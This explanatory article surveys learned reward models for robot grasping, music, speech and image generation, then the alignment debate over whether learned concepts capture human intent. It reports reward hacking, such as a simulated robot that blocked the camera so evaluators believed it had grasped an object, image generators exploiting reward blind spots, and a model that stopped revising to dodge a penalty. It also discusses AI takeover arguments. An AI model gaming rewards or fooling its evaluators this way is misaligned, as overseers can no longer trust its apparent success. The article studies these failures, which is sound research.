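| Firm | 0.99 | 0.94 | 1.93 |

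The firm grasp has the highest sum, because its extra stability makes up for its roughness. The threshold rules it out, so the robot picks the medium grasp. The robot lifts the toy only if the predicted stability is also above 0.95. Otherwise it moves its hand and tries again.

The network predicted both results correctly 88.24% of the time, 3.27 percentage points more than a version without touch. This accuracy may be somewhat inflated, because versions of the same grasp probably appeared in both the training and the test data. Nakahara and Calandra turned each grasp into six examples, using sensor readings from different moments and different crops of the images. If they had kept all six in the same set, the number of test examples with each result would be a multiple of six, but one test set had 441 stable and gentle examples.

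The tests on the real robot don't have this problem. In 100 attempts with each version, the full network produced stable and gentle grasps 17 percentage points more often than the version without touch and 44 points more often than random grasping. This is good evidence that touch helped, mainly with stability. The version without touch was still good at grasping gently, since the finger positions largely determine how hard the hand squeezes this toy. Touch might matter more for gentleness if the robot handled objects of varying size and stiffness.

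### Most fragile things don't squeak

The gentleness label is essentially a one-line program:

```
gentle = max(abs(recording)) <= threshold
```

Nakahara and Calandra defined gentleness in code, and the network learned to predict the program's output. The program works because they chose a toy that makes a noise before it is harmed. They still had to tune the threshold by hand, and the program seems to have counted some grasps as rough because of the robot's own noise, when the fingers had missed the toy. They list the simple threshold as a limitation and suggest that a learned measure could replace it.

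Many objects make a sound under too much force. A plastic cup crackles, for example, but drinking glasses and china bowls are usually silent until they break. Collecting the data would have used up 527 objects if each rough grasp had broken one instead of making a toy squeak. The framework could also use another measure of gentleness, such as how much an object visibly deforms, but this doesn't help with glass either.

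Sound can give some evidence of what an object is made of. A light tap makes a crystal glass ring and an acrylic one thud, even if the two look identical in a photograph. But a steel goblet rings too, so a network would still need people's judgements or records of breakages to learn which sounds go with fragile objects. Touch has a similar limit. A light squeeze shows how stiff an object is, but a soft object may be fragile like tofu or durable like a sponge, and a stiff one may be fragile like a wine glass or durable like a metal pan.

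### Asking for a gentle grip

A robot can also learn to use less force whenever someone asks it to, without any warning from the object. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Tabero*, built a simulated benchmark for this. They took existing demonstrations of tabletop tasks and replayed them with a gripper that had simulated touch sensors. To vary the force, they changed the gripper's stiffness K. If the program tells the gripper to close to a width that is δ narrower than the object, the steady grip force is roughly

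force = K·δ

With δ at 1 cm, a stiffness of 2,000 newtons per metre gives a force of 20 newtons, and a stiffness of 500 gives 5. Wu and colleagues added "firmly" or "tightly" to the instructions for the stiffest setting and "gently" or "softly" for the less stiff ones.

A policy trained on these recordings takes camera images, touch and the instruction. It outputs a movement and a target grip force. A separate controller compares the target with the force at the fingertips and tightens or loosens the gripper to match. The benchmark then measures the average and peak grip force as well as the success rate. These are the results on nine tasks:

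| Version | Success, firm / gentle | Average grip in newtons, firm / gentle |
|---|---|---|
| "Gently" means 25% stiffness | 87% / 79% | 31.3 / 8.5 |
| "Gently" means 10% stiffness | 86% / 52% | 32.4 / 3.7 |
| No touch, gripper only opens or closes | 86% / 87% | 35.8 / 34.6 |

In the first row, the word "gently" cut the average grip by 73% and the peak by 68%, but it also lowered the success rate by eight percentage points. The second row shows that less force isn't always safer. If a glass weighs 300 grams and the fingertips have a friction coefficient of 0.5, the two fingers have to press with a combined force of about 5.9 newtons to hold it. A grip of 8.5 newtons is enough, but at 3.7 newtons the glass slips out and may break on the floor.

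The last row doesn't isolate the effect of touch, because that version also lacked any way to command a medium force, though Wu and colleagues take it as evidence that touch is critical. Their test of gentle instructions at 10% stiffness is more informative. A policy with touch as an input but no training on force targets succeeded 1% of the time, compared with 45% for a policy with force targets but no touch input and 52% for one with both. Most of the improvement therefore came from teaching the policy to output a force. The system still needed touch, because the fingertip sensors supplied the training targets and the controller's measurements.

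The policy learned little about what words it hadn't seen in training mean. "Lightly" produced an average grip of 14.5 newtons and "forcefully" 18.1, while the grips for "gently" and "firmly" were almost 29 newtons apart. The policy also doesn't decide which objects need care. In the kitchen, the owner would have to say "gently" for the glass, or a fragility detector would have to add the word to the instruction.

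### Learning what sounds pleasant

People who judge fragility from a photograph can be wrong about the object, but no hidden fact could prove most listeners wrong about whether music is pleasant. Listeners still disagree with one another, and it is hard to write down what they like. *MusicRL* (Cideron, Girgin and colleagues, 2024) describes earlier music generators whose designers tried to capture it in rules, such as staying in key and not repeating a note too often. The rules could be incomplete or contradict one another, and someone had to decide how much each one counted.

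Cideron and colleagues instead learned a reward from listeners for MusicLM, a model that generates music from a written description. The process had three steps:

1. A user typed a description, and MusicLM generated two 20-second clips. The user could give a trophy to the better one, with no instructions about what "better" meant. This produced 300,000 choices by users who had listened to both clips.
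2. A network learned to turn a description and a clip into a score, using the Bradley-Terry model. It started from MusicLM's own trained values, because a network that started from random values did no better than chance.
3. MusicLM generated new clips and trained on their scores by reinforcement learning, while a penalty kept the model close to its original version.

Experienced listeners preferred the resulting music to the original MusicLM's in 74% of comparisons, ignoring ties. A version that also trained on rewards for audio quality and for matching the description won 87%.

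The reward predicted only 60% of users' choices in new pairs. When the research team judged 156 pairs, they also agreed with the users 60% of the time. A reward could still score higher than that. If 72% of listeners prefer clip A, two random listeners agree only about 60% of the time, but a network that always picks A matches 72% of the votes.

Users seem to have responded to how the music developed. Cutting the clips to three to five seconds lowered the network's accuracy to about 56%, and audio quality alone predicted 53% of the choices. Removing the description from the network's input barely changed its accuracy. *CMI-RewardBench* (2026) likewise concludes that people's overall preferences depend far more on musical appeal than on how well a clip fits its description.

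*TuneJury* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) presents a smaller and more recent reward for music. Existing networks, left unchanged, convert the clip and its description into embeddings totalling 2,048 numbers. A small network, again trained with the Bradley-Terry model, turns these into one score. The training data is about 17,500 human-rated pairs, most of them from a survey of 2,500 people in *Benchmarking Music Generation Models and Metrics via Human Preference Studies* (Grötschla, Solak and colleagues, 2025).

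TuneJury picked the clip that people preferred in 70.9% of 2,035 new pairs. It was right about 46% of the time when its scores for the two clips were almost equal and about 97% of the time when they were far apart, so the size of the gap is a useful guide to how far to trust its answer. On another test set, TuneJury matched the original votes on 71.9% of all 1,340 pairs. In a small check on 30 of those pairs, two of the researchers matched the votes 63% and 70% of the time and each other 87% of the time.

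TuneJury did less well with music made by people. In one test, listeners rated real recordings above the output of four music generators, but TuneJury ranked the recordings third, behind two of the generators. Kim and colleagues suggest this is partly because few of the training pairs included real music.

### Learning what sounds natural

Listeners' judgements can also train a reward for natural speech. *SpeechJudge* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) collected judgements on 99,000 pairs of generated clips and trained a reward model on them. *REAL* (Song, Lian and colleagues, 2026) used almost 12,000 of SpeechJudge's Chinese pairs to train a newer model, REAL-Judge. It added written reports of where the clips differ, such as a badly placed pause at a particular second. REAL-Judge learns to write such a report before it picks the more lifelike clip.

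| Model | Agreement on clear differences | Agreement on subtle differences |
|---|---|---|
| REAL-Judge | 84.4% | 65.4% |
| SpeechJudge | 83.0% | 58.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 79.8% | 67.3% |

Ten people judged each subtle pair, and Song and colleagues kept only the 207 pairs on which at least seven of them agreed. The average listener therefore agreed with the majority at least 70% of the time, more often than any model they tested. They also tried a simple rule that picks the clip speech-recognition software transcribes with fewer errors. It matched listeners on only 6.8% of the subtle pairs, probably because the software usually transcribed both clips perfectly, so the rule produced a tie.

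People's ratings of speech are noisy too. In *GSRM*, Shen, Jayashankar and colleagues (2026) randomly split each recording's raters into two groups, and the groups' average scores correlated at only 0.53.

Some of what listeners agree on has little to do with naturalness. Huo, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Louder, Longer, Livelier*, played the same speech clip at two volumes, 6 decibels apart. With ties counted as half, five speech-judging models preferred the louder version 58% of the time on average, and human listeners preferred it 61% of the time. As with the fragility labels, more votes wouldn't remove a bias that the voters share. The designer would have to set all the clips to the same volume before anyone compared them.

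## What does the learned reward really measure?

If listeners prefer louder speech, they will tend to call louder clips more natural. A network trained on their votes can then score clips by volume and still predict many of the votes correctly. Volume is a correlated cue, meaning that it goes along with naturalness in the training data but isn't the same thing.

### Shiny or fragile?

Suppose the owner labels four objects for the fragility detector, and both fragile ones happen to be shiny. The last row shows an object the robot encounters later.

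| Object | Shiny | Fragile | Score if the network learned "fragile" | Score if it learned "shiny" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drinking glass | Yes | Yes | 1 | 1 |
| Glazed china bowl | Yes | Yes | 1 | 1 |
| Matt plastic cup | No | No | 0 | 0 |
| Wooden spoon | No | No | 0 | 0 |
| New: frosted wine glass | No | Yes | 1 | 0 |

The four labels fit both "fragile" and "shiny" perfectly. A bright highlight is probably easier to detect from pixels than a brittle material, so the network may well learn "shiny". As with the coffee cup and the laptop, more examples of the same coincidence wouldn't help. Testing on such examples wouldn't reveal the problem either, because a "shiny" network and a "fragile" network would both get every answer right. They differ only on objects like the frosted glass, which a robot using the "shiny" network will carry at full speed.

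*Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) gives a well-known example from the video game CoinRun. The coin is always at the right end of the level, so an agent can learn to run to the right instead of to get the coin.

### Accurate rewards, bad behaviour

*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He et al., 2022) measured how much harm such cues can do. Its main simulated tasks were reaching a target with a two-jointed arm, feeding a person with a spoon, and scratching an itch on a person's arm. In each task, a true reward formula took the place of a human judge.

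The researchers started with a well-trained policy and replaced some, all or none of its actions with random ones. This produced 324 recordings, ranging from skilled to very poor. They compared all 52,326 pairs of recordings and trained a small network on the results with the Bradley-Terry model. They then trained a new policy for a million steps with that network as its reward.

| Task | Reward's accuracy on new pairs | Success with the learned reward | Success with the true reward |
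|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

On all three tasks, the learned reward gave the bad policy a higher total than the good one, so the bad policies had not simply failed to learn. In feeding, for example, the learned totals were 277 for the bad policy and 124 for the good one, while the true totals were −27 and 129.

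The learned feeding reward used the wrong kind of distance. If the spoon's distance is positive in front of the mouth and negative behind it, the true reward is highest at zero. But in almost all the recordings the spoon approached from the front, where a smaller distance was always better. The network learned that smaller is always better, even below zero, so the robot moved the spoon towards the back of the person's head and even behind it.

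In the reaching task, the robot folded its arm and spun. Joint speed was weakly correlated with reward in the recordings, and the network gave it a small positive weight. That weight hardly mattered at ordinary speeds. At a weight of 0.1, for instance, a speed of 2 adds only 0.2 points, but a speed of 100 adds 10, which can outweigh everything else in the reward.

More data of the same type helped most in feeding. Increasing the number of comparisons from 780 to 52,326 raised success from 6% to 60% in feeding, but only from 4% to 10% in reaching and from 0% to 1% in scratching. Reward learning worked better for a simulated running robot, whose true reward depended almost entirely on forward speed, one of the network's inputs. With the two larger datasets, the robot's learned reward was roughly correct.

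In another version of the feeding task, hiding information about the food from the reward network cut the policy's success rate from 97% to 4%. The robot still brought the spoon to the person's mouth but spilled the food on the way. A fragility reward has the same problem if it receives no information about an object's material.

### The policy searches for the errors

Training on a learned reward steers a policy toward situations that the network overrates, as happened with the robot with the odd arm position. High scores would overstate true quality even if the errors were random. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, analyze a score that equals true quality plus independent noise. If both follow a bell curve and vary equally, a clearing that scores 4 points above average is on average only 2 points better. Under these assumptions, a higher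 score still always means a better expected result. For true quality to fall as the score rises, the errors have to behave differently, for example by growing larger in unfamiliar situations.

Tien and colleagues found signs of this in a larger network, which had used its extra capacity to fit the recordings. On a scale where 0 is a perfect match, it was closer to the true reward than a smaller network on the original recordings (0.21 compared with 0.23), but further away on the behaviour that the policies produced (0.71 compared with 0.60).

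A policy can also exploit the person who gives the labels. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a report on the video-comparison work, describes a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp objects. Instead, it learned to place its hand between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to grasp the object. The evaluators approved because they couldn't judge depth from that angle. Here, the network may have predicted their judgements well. The researchers fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene as depth cues.

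### How quality rises and then falls

Measuring this effect requires many judgements of true quality, which are too expensive to collect from people. Gao and colleagues therefore used a large reward model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold" model, to provide the judgements. They trained smaller reward models on its choices between pairs of written answers, taken from a set of 100,000 comparisons. They then optimised against the smaller models while tracking the gold model's score.

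The simplest way to optimise is to generate n answers and keep the one that the small model scores highest. The gold score then followed this formula:

gold score = d·(α − β·d)

Here, d measures how far the selected answers have moved from the language model's usual ones. Its square is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities, which for this method is ln n − (n − 1)/n. The constant α sets how quickly quality rises at first, and β how strongly the errors pull it down. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the formula gives:

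| Answers to choose from | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.2 | 0.83 |
| 148 | 2.0 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.4 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.2 | 0.66 |

Choosing from 60,000 answers gives a worse result here than choosing from 10, although the small model's score is higher. Gao and colleagues developed their formula on data for up to 1,000 answers and then tested it on up to 60,000, which is stronger evidence than fitting a curve to all the data afterwards. Reinforcement learning followed a similar curve, with ln d in place of the second d. Larger reward models and more data gave better gold scores, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance.

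Recent work suggests that extra labels bring slow gains. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove a limit on how much true quality can improve in a simplified model:

gain ≤ σ·√(2·min(K, ln(1 + 2pM)))

M is the number of comparisons, K is how far the policy may move (the square of d), σ is the spread in true quality, and p is the share of possible answers that suit a given request. If p is 1 and K is large, increasing the comparisons from a thousand to a million raises the limit by only about 38%. The formula also implies that K should grow with the logarithm of M. If K grows more slowly, the policy misses improvements the data could support, and if K grows faster, the policy may exploit the reward's errors.

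In experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons and a 70-billion-parameter gold model, a law of this form accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation in performance. Both studies used text, with a model as the judge, so their constants wouldn't carry over to a robot with a camera.

### Pictures that score well and look wrong

Image generators show the same problem. In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) trained the generator Janus-Pro using HPS, a network that predicts which pictures people will prefer, as the reward. The generator learned to produce striking but over-saturated colours. Its pictures, like those of generators trained on other rewards, also contained bent tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and, in one case, a human body merged with a bear's head.

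To find out why training didn't remove these defects, the researchers assembled 202 pairs of pictures, each with a clean picture and a visibly defective one for the same description. HPS scored the clean picture higher in 53% of pairs, which is close to guessing. Another network, which scores beauty, did so in only 42%. A generator could therefore distort objects with almost no loss of reward.

The effect of training on HPS on overall quality depended on the generator. On a benchmark that uses GPT-4o as the judge, the training raised the score of the one-billion-parameter version of Janus-Pro from 0.28 to 0.36 but lowered that of the seven-billion version from 0.47 to 0.45. The larger version's pictures became more attractive (from 0.55 to 0.65) but less realistic (from 0.55 to 0.47).

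Combining HPS with an object detector helped, but the distortions remained. Hong and colleagues then added a reward that targets them. They asked an existing vision-language model whether a picture contained unrealistic defects, and used about 200 example pictures to improve the question's wording automatically. The reward is the model's probability of answering "no". It scored 80% on the pairs and, when combined with HPS, raised the larger generator's realism from 0.47 to 0.66, though the pictures became less attractive. This repair is effective and takes little effort, but it requires someone to notice the defects first.

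In *Pref-GRPO* (2025), a generator's HPSv2 score kept rising while the quality of its images collapsed at around step 160. The paper attributes part of this to the training algorithm, which generates several pictures for one description and rescales their scores to a standard spread. Scores of 0.331, 0.332 and 0.333 become about −1.2, 0 and 1.2, exactly as 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 would. Meaningless differences between similar pictures can then influence training. Comparing the pictures in pairs instead kept the scores further apart and avoided the collapse.

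### Charts that are 99% similar

*Visual-ERM* (Liu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) studies models that write code to redraw a chart or table from an image. One common reward compares embeddings of the original and redrawn images from DINO, a vision network of the same family as the one in Rewarding DINO. It gave one redrawn chart a similarity above 0.99 even though the colour bar, the bubble positions and the vertical axis were wrong. This is a real case of the problem in the invented cracked glass example, which also scored 0.99. Training teaches such networks to ignore small shifts, which don't change what object a photo shows but do change the data in a chart. A reward that compared only the text of the code did no better, giving 0.92 to a table with wrong numbers and headings.

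Their alternative, Visual-ERM, is a vision-language model trained to list the differences between two pictures and rate the severity of each. The reward falls as the total severity rises. GPT-5-mini supplied the training labels.

When Liu and colleagues trained models on each reward, the text and image rewards rose quickly and then levelled off, which they attribute to reward hacking. Visual-ERM's reward kept rising. These curves are weak evidence by themselves, because each shows a reward's own score, and the HPS score also kept rising while the pictures got worse. The results on separate benchmarks are more convincing:

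| Training reward | Charts | Tables |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69.6 | 76.8 |
| Image similarity | 76.1 | 65.3 |
| Visual-ERM | 78.0 | 79.5 |

A flawed reward can work well on tasks that don't depend on what it leaves out. Image similarity achieved more than three quarters of Visual-ERM's improvement on charts, but it clearly hurt performance on tables, which depend on small text that the embedding mostly fails to capture. The text reward also lowered the table score slightly, to 74.8.

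Visual-ERM also often misses differences between pictures or reports ones that aren't there. On 1,335 pairs with known differences, it scored 42 out of 100 on a strict measure that combines both kinds of error. Gemini 3 Flash scored 41, and the model that Visual-ERM started from scored 5. A policy trained hard enough on Visual-ERM's reward could presumably learn to make the errors that Visual-ERM misses.

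### Fresh labels and varied scenes

The most direct remedy is to keep asking people about the policy's latest behaviour. In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*, agents did badly when all the labels came from the start of training. One agent learned to avoid losing points in the table-tennis game Pong but not to score any, so it played endless, repetitive volleys. Collecting labels throughout training prevented this kind of behaviour, and 5,000 labels took only about five hours of human time.

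Adding comparisons from the latest policy doesn't always work. Tien and colleagues tried it for 50 rounds in what they call a preliminary test, each time adding comparisons that involved ten recordings from the latest policy. The reward still had a very low test error, and the policy still performed poorly. New labels also wouldn't have exposed the apparent grasp, because the evaluators would have been fooled again. In a real kitchen, collecting new examples of rough handling would mean breaking glasses.

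A designer can instead vary the training scenes to break up coincidences, for example by adding frosted glasses and polished pans. This requires a good guess about which cue the network might use. Varying the images automatically takes less work. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) describes a reward trained on about 5 million votes, with random changes to each picture's brightness, contrast and saturation and some added noise. Its designers still included a separate penalty for the reward hacking they had observed. Random changes can also destroy useful evidence, such as a highlight on a rim, which is a poor definition of fragility but may help the network recognise glass.

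Another option is to remove misleading inputs. When Tien and colleagues removed the joint angles, joint speeds and other irrelevant numbers from the reaching reward, performance improved drastically. This didn't help with feeding, because the distance that misled the reward was also necessary for computing it correctly. For scratching, they added an input that indicated whether the robot had just made a proper scratching movement. The network could already have worked this out from its other inputs, but the policy did much better with the added one. That result supports teaching a robot one concept at a time, as feature traces do.

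### Ensembles, abstention and limits on the policy

An ensemble is a group of networks trained separately for the same job. Disagreement between them suggests that a situation is unfamiliar. Suppose three networks score a careful grip 0.80, 0.78 and 0.82, and score a grip that hides the glass's rim 0.99, 0.97 and 0.50. The averages are 0.80 and 0.82, so a robot that maximises the average will hide the rim. If the reward is instead the lowest of the three scores, the robot will choose the careful grip, which gets 0.78 while the other gets 0.50.

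Aouad and colleagues cite several studies in which ensembles and similarly pessimistic rewards reduced over-optimisation. Ensembles take more computing time, and a pessimistic reward may discourage good behaviour simply because it is new. Ensembles also can't catch an error that all their members share. If all three networks learned from the four objects in the first table, they may all confidently score the frosted glass as sturdy. Using disagreement within an ensemble to choose questions for people isn't reliable, since it made performance worse on some tasks in the video-comparison experiments.

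A detector could also abstain when its confidence is low. The program then needs a default, and the safe default is to treat the object as fragile. As with a lower cut-off, the robot would carry some pans more slowly than it needs to. With the opposite default, the robot could earn more reward by making objects hard to recognise.

People can abstain too, and the harm this does is harder to notice. Tien and colleagues simulated a user who skipped every pair in which both recordings were bad, as a person reasonably might when there is little to choose between them. The reward's test accuracy was at least as good as with complete labels, but the policy performed far worse. The network had probably learned too little about which bad behaviour was better, and a policy produces almost nothing but bad behaviour early in training.

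Designers often limit how far the policy can move from familiar behaviour. In Gao and colleagues' main comparison, a penalty for moving away had the same effect as stopping training early. Early stopping can prevent a model from collapsing, but *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026) argues that it leaves the causes of reward hacking in place. Early stopping also requires an independent measure of quality, since the learned reward may still be rising when training should stop. Tien and colleagues used a second network to detect and penalise unfamiliar behaviour, but performance got even worse because the policy now had two networks to exploit.

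### Looking at what the network responds to

A saliency map shows how much a small change in each input would alter the reward. Tien and colleagues calculated one for every step of a recording. In the feeding task, the maps showed that moving the spoon further in the same direction still raised the reward when the spoon was behind the person's head, where it should have lowered it. In the reaching task, they showed the small positive weight on joint speed. Either problem would have been a good reason not to use the reward.

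These rewards had at most a few dozen named inputs. The pixel values in a camera image have no names, and a map that highlights the rim of a glass doesn't show whether the network is responding to its thinness or its shine. A better test for images is to change one property at a time. The owner could photograph the same glass with and without a bright lamp behind the camera. If the fragility score falls from 0.9 to 0.3 without the lamp, the network is relying on the shine, but she would only discover this if she thought to test the lamp.

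Splitting the score into written criteria makes some errors easier to spot. *AutoRubric-T2I* (2026) examines a picture that a generator optimised for HPSv3, a later version of HPS. The picture's overall score was high, but separate criteria showed that it did well on superficial visual quality and badly on structure and the details of the request. Visual-ERM's list of differences has the same advantage. But such explanations also come from a model and can be as wrong as the score. For example, Gemini Robotics-ER described a robot pulling on a drawer that stayed shut.

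### Are handwritten rewards any safer?

A person can read a handwritten reward. OpenAI published one for the one-legged robot's backflip, which took two hours to write. In words, it is

reward = backward spin · (1 + 0.3·height + 0.1·joint effort + 0.05·backward speed)

The formula rewards spinning backwards, and more so when the robot is high up. It has no term for the robot landing on its foot or for the style of the flip. The robot learned to flip, but OpenAI found the flip much less elegant than the one learned from human comparisons. A reader can spot the missing terms before training starts, which is impossible when the reward is a neural network with thousands of unnamed values.

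Policies exploit handwritten rewards too. *ReLook* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trained a language model to write web pages and then revise them using a vision-language model's comments on screenshots. Some revisions made the page worse, so the researchers added a penalty for that. The language model then revised less often, which avoided the penalty without improving any pages. Because the penalty was so simple, the cause was easy to find. The researchers replaced the penalty with a procedure that accepts a revision only if it scores higher than the best version so far.

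ReLook also shows how to combine the two kinds of reward. A vision-language model judges how the page looks, which would be very hard to write as a formula, and a fixed rule sets the reward to zero if the page fails to display. For the dining table, a similar rule could cancel the whole reward whenever a microphone records breaking glass. The learned part would then only need to penalize rough handling that doesn't break anything and breakages that the microphone misses.

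## Does learning the concept capture what people intend?

Suppose the robot puts a drinking glass in the sink, and the glass has a hairline crack on the side facing away from the camera. The microphone recorded nothing unusual, and the glass looks undamaged in the image. The owner wants an undamaged glass, but a reward trained on people's judgements of such images will score this one as a success.

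Researchers disagree about whether failures like this are a temporary technical problem or a sign of a deeper one. Their debate is mostly about AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend, and its examples are often much larger in scale than the sink example. There, "fragile" usually describes human values rather than objects.

### Smiles and smiley faces

In 2001, Bill Hibbard proposed a way to make highly intelligent machines love people. Simple machines would learn to recognise happiness in faces, voices and body language. Designers would then build what those machines had learned into more intelligent machines as their basic reward. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, warned that such a machine might fill the galaxy with tiny molecular smiley faces. Hibbard replied that a machine far more intelligent than people would recognise expressions better than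 people do, so it would never confuse a molecule with a smile.

Yudkowsky's essay *Magical Categories* (2008) argues that this reply assumes there is only one way to extend a set of examples. For example, the training photographs might show three smiles, labelled positive, and some frowns, cats, a boat and a car, labelled negative. A machine could fit all of these labels whether or not it would later count a molecular smiley face as a smile.

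Labels alone don't determine how a concept applies to unlabelled images. A black-and-white image of 2 by 2 pixels has 2⁴ = 16 possible versions. A yes-or-no concept either includes or excludes each version, so there are 2¹⁶ = 65,536 possible concepts. If a person labels 10 of the 16 images, 2⁶ = 64 concepts still fit, and half of them include any given unlabelled image. Yudkowsky considers an image of 256 by 256 pixels, which has 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ versions, so nobody could label more than a negligible share. How the learner classifies the rest depends on its inductive bias, its tendency to prefer some of the fitting concepts to others.

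Yudkowsky doubts that this bias will match people's own, because where people draw a boundary depends on what they want. Someone sorting paintings might say that the Mona Lisa is smiling, although she is only paint. Hibbard rejects the molecular face because he doesn't want machines to make such things. Similarly, the owner might consider a glass with a hairline crack intact if it holds pencils, but not if she is about to fill it with hot tea. If her training photographs showed only whole and shattered glasses, her labels contain no information about when a crack matters to her.

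The essay then supposes that Hibbard gets a perfect smile detector. A machine rewarded for smiles would behave well while it was weak, because it could get smiles only by pleasing people. Once it was powerful enough, it could wire people's faces into permanent smiles. The detector would still identify every smile correctly, but Hibbard wanted people to be happy, and smiles were only a sign of that.

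The counting argument is good evidence that examples alone don't determine a concept. It is much weaker evidence that a network will learn a bad one, because training doesn't select at random among the concepts that fit the examples. If it did, networks would classify new photographs correctly only half the time, and ordinary image classifiers do far better.

### The case for learned concepts

Katja Grace's *But exactly how complex and fragile* (2019) discusses a related argument, the traditional one that human values are complex, so nobody can write them all down, and fragile, so even a small omission ruins the result. Carlsmith's *Value fragility and AI takeover* (2024) defines fragility more carefully, as the tendency of slightly different sets of values to produce very different outcomes when optimised to an extreme.

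Grace notes that in the usual examples, a person writes a description of a good future and forgets something essential, such as consciousness. She compares this to describing a face and forgetting the nostrils. A network that learns from pictures of faces makes different and usually smaller mistakes, and she expects the same of one that learns what human flourishing looks like. She also thinks a hundred people writing a description for a hundred years might get quite close.

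Grace also argues that an AI system's mistakes are permanent if it takes over the world suddenly, but that when people can keep modifying it, the outcome depends on whether they correct its mistakes faster than its influence grows. She points out that the world is already full of agents with somewhat different aims, such as companies, and that laws and social pressure keep them partly in line. The owner can likewise correct her robot by retraining the detector the day after a glass leaks.

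In the comments, the alignment researcher John Wentworth objected that calling a mistake "small" means nothing until someone specifies how to measure distance. Two outcomes that are very different to a person may be close together in a network's embedding, as with the cracked and intact glasses in the goal-image example. Rohin Shah replied that networks can learn the right measure from data. He argued that simple handwritten rules for vision or speech would be fragile too, yet trained networks handle both well.

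Wentworth and Shah agreed more than it first seemed, since both expected that a network with rich enough data would learn roughly the human concept of a tree. But Wentworth didn't expect the same to be true of values, and he considered a method useless for safety if nobody could verify that it had worked. Shah predicted what would probably happen but didn't claim that anyone could guarantee it.

Another commenter proposed finding the image that a classifier scores as most cat-like and checking whether it looks like a cat. When researchers adjust an image only to activate part of a network more strongly, they often get noise and strange patterns. This weakens Grace's comparison with faces, because image generators produce convincing faces mainly by imitating typical ones, whereas a robot that maximises a reward searches for the highest possible score.

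### Can a program just ask a language model?

Matthew Barnett brought language models into the argument with *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023). He separates two problems that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky works, had described. The first is to specify a function that distinguishes good outcomes from bad ones, and the second is to get an AI system to pursue the good ones. Barnett argues that GPT-4 made the first problem look easier than MIRI had suggested.

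In one of Yudkowsky's older examples, a person wishes for their mother to be far from the centre of a burning building. A genie that takes this literally might throw her out of the building. GPT-4 generally does what people mean, and it gives reasonable answers to ethical questions. Barnett therefore expected that programs would soon be able to query a model that handles images about whether an outcome was good, and get an answer about as reliable as an ordinary person's. He claims that GPT-4 will reveal its judgement when asked, whereas a system that merely understood people might lie or stay silent. He doesn't claim that GPT-4 cares about human values.

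Work on robot reward models such as RoboReward has since tested a small version of this proposal. The models' scores were useful for training, but not yet as good as a person's.

If someone described the cracked glass to a modern language model, it would very probably predict that the owner would mind the crack. But the robot can only give the model an image from the side where the crack doesn't show, so even a function that judges outcomes perfectly would lack the information to judge this one.

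### Recognising a concept and pursuing it

Yudkowsky replied to Barnett that he had never expected a superintelligence to have trouble predicting what people approve of. He considered it hard to get a concept into a system's preferences, but not into its predictions. He compared better predictions to smoother ball bearings for a perpetual-motion machine, which are useful but don't address the main obstacle. He argued that a concept's complexity matters because the whole concept has to end up in the system's preferences.

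One commenter on Barnett's essay summarised the optimists' answer as a very short program that calls GPT and asks it what's good. A sceptic responded that "dial a random phone number and ask whoever answers" is just as short and doesn't solve alignment. The comparison is a little unfair, because a language model can receive the full context and answer at every step, which a stranger on the phone can't. But it shows that a good adviser isn't enough, because the system also has to act on the advice for the right reason and not look for ways to get a "yes".

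In the kitchen, the reward network and the policy are usually separate, so what the network detects can differ from what the policy pursues. The reward network may detect every visible crack, but the policy learns whatever behaviour raises the score. If every crack in training faced the camera and the robot couldn't turn the glass, a policy that avoids cracked glasses would earn exactly the same reward as one that avoids visible cracks.

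*Alexander and Yudkowsky on AGI goals* discusses a similar example. A child whose parents punish him for stealing cookies might learn "never steal" or "don't steal if you'll get caught". Scott Alexander suggests that a five-year-old who gets caught every time, even when he expects not to, may learn "never steal" and keep the rule as an adult. Yudkowsky replies that people have innate instincts, and that the Soviet Union failed when it tried to mould a new kind of person by training alone. Both could be right about children, but a robot's policy starts without those instincts, so neither case shows clearly what the policy would learn.

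MIRI has also used evolution as a warning. Its 2017 research agenda, quoted by Barnett, points out that people understand why natural selection made sex pleasurable but still use contraception. Understanding the process that shaped them didn't make them adopt its "goal". A reasonable reply is that early humans had no concept of genetic fitness for evolution to turn into a motive, while a network trained on human text has concepts such as honesty and harm before anyone trains its behaviour. We don't yet know whether training attaches motives to those concepts or to something simpler that earns the same reward.

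Some participants asked how anyone could know that GPT-4 only predicts human preferences and doesn't have any. Vojta Kovarik thought that current models do care about people's preferences to some extent. His main worry was whether this would hold up in much more powerful systems under much stronger optimisation. He said he would become more optimistic if developers could make models that resist jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's rules) without extra filters on inputs and outputs. This is a useful test because it checks whether good behaviour survives deliberate attempts to break it.

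### The owner wants a glass, not a picture of one

In *The Pointers Problem* (2020), Wentworth describes a problem that would remain even if the robot sincerely tried to help. He argues that people care about things in the world as they understand it, such as trees, cars and other people's happiness. These are latent variables, which people infer from what they see and hear but never observe directly. An owner who cares about cracks wants the glass to be undamaged, even on the side she can't see.

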